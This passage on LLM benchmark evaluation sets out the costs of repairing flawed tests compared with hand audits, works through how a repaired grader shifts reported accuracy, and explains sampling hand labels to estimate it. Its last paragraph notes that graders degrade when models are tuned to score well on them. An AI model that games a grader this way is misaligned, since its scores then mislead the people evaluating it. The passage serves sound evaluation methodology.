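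Repairing a benchmark's tests takes more work than an audit. Someone has to write or generate the new tests, check that they accept valid solutions, and run them on every model's outputs. Old scores aren't comparable with new ones unless the evaluator regrades those models too. For a single score, labeling 100 outputs by hand is usually less work. For a leaderboard with 20 models, separate audits of that size would require 2,000 labels, and part of that effort might be better spent on repairing the tests.

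A repaired grader can introduce new errors. In the original version of the worked example, none of the failed answers were correct. Suppose new tests reject 24 of the 32 false positives but also 15 correct answers. The reported accuracy then falls from 80% to 72.2% (361/500), below the true 73.6%. The size of the drop is not enough to determine how many of the 39 changed verdicts were right.

The auditor can find out by reading all 39 and using the other 61 labels on a random sample of the 361 remaining passes. Only about 2% of those passes are wrong, so the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for an audit of the original passes. Because the sample would contain so few errors, the auditor should report an exact interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* similarly treats better model judges and human calibration as complementary. A better judge reduces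 the variance, and the hand labels keep the estimate valid regardless of the judge's quality.

The correction may also become outdated. Fisch and colleagues warn that automatic graders can become much less accurate when developers tune models to score well on them. A false-positive share measured when the tests were new could therefore be too low for a model that someone has since trained to pass them.
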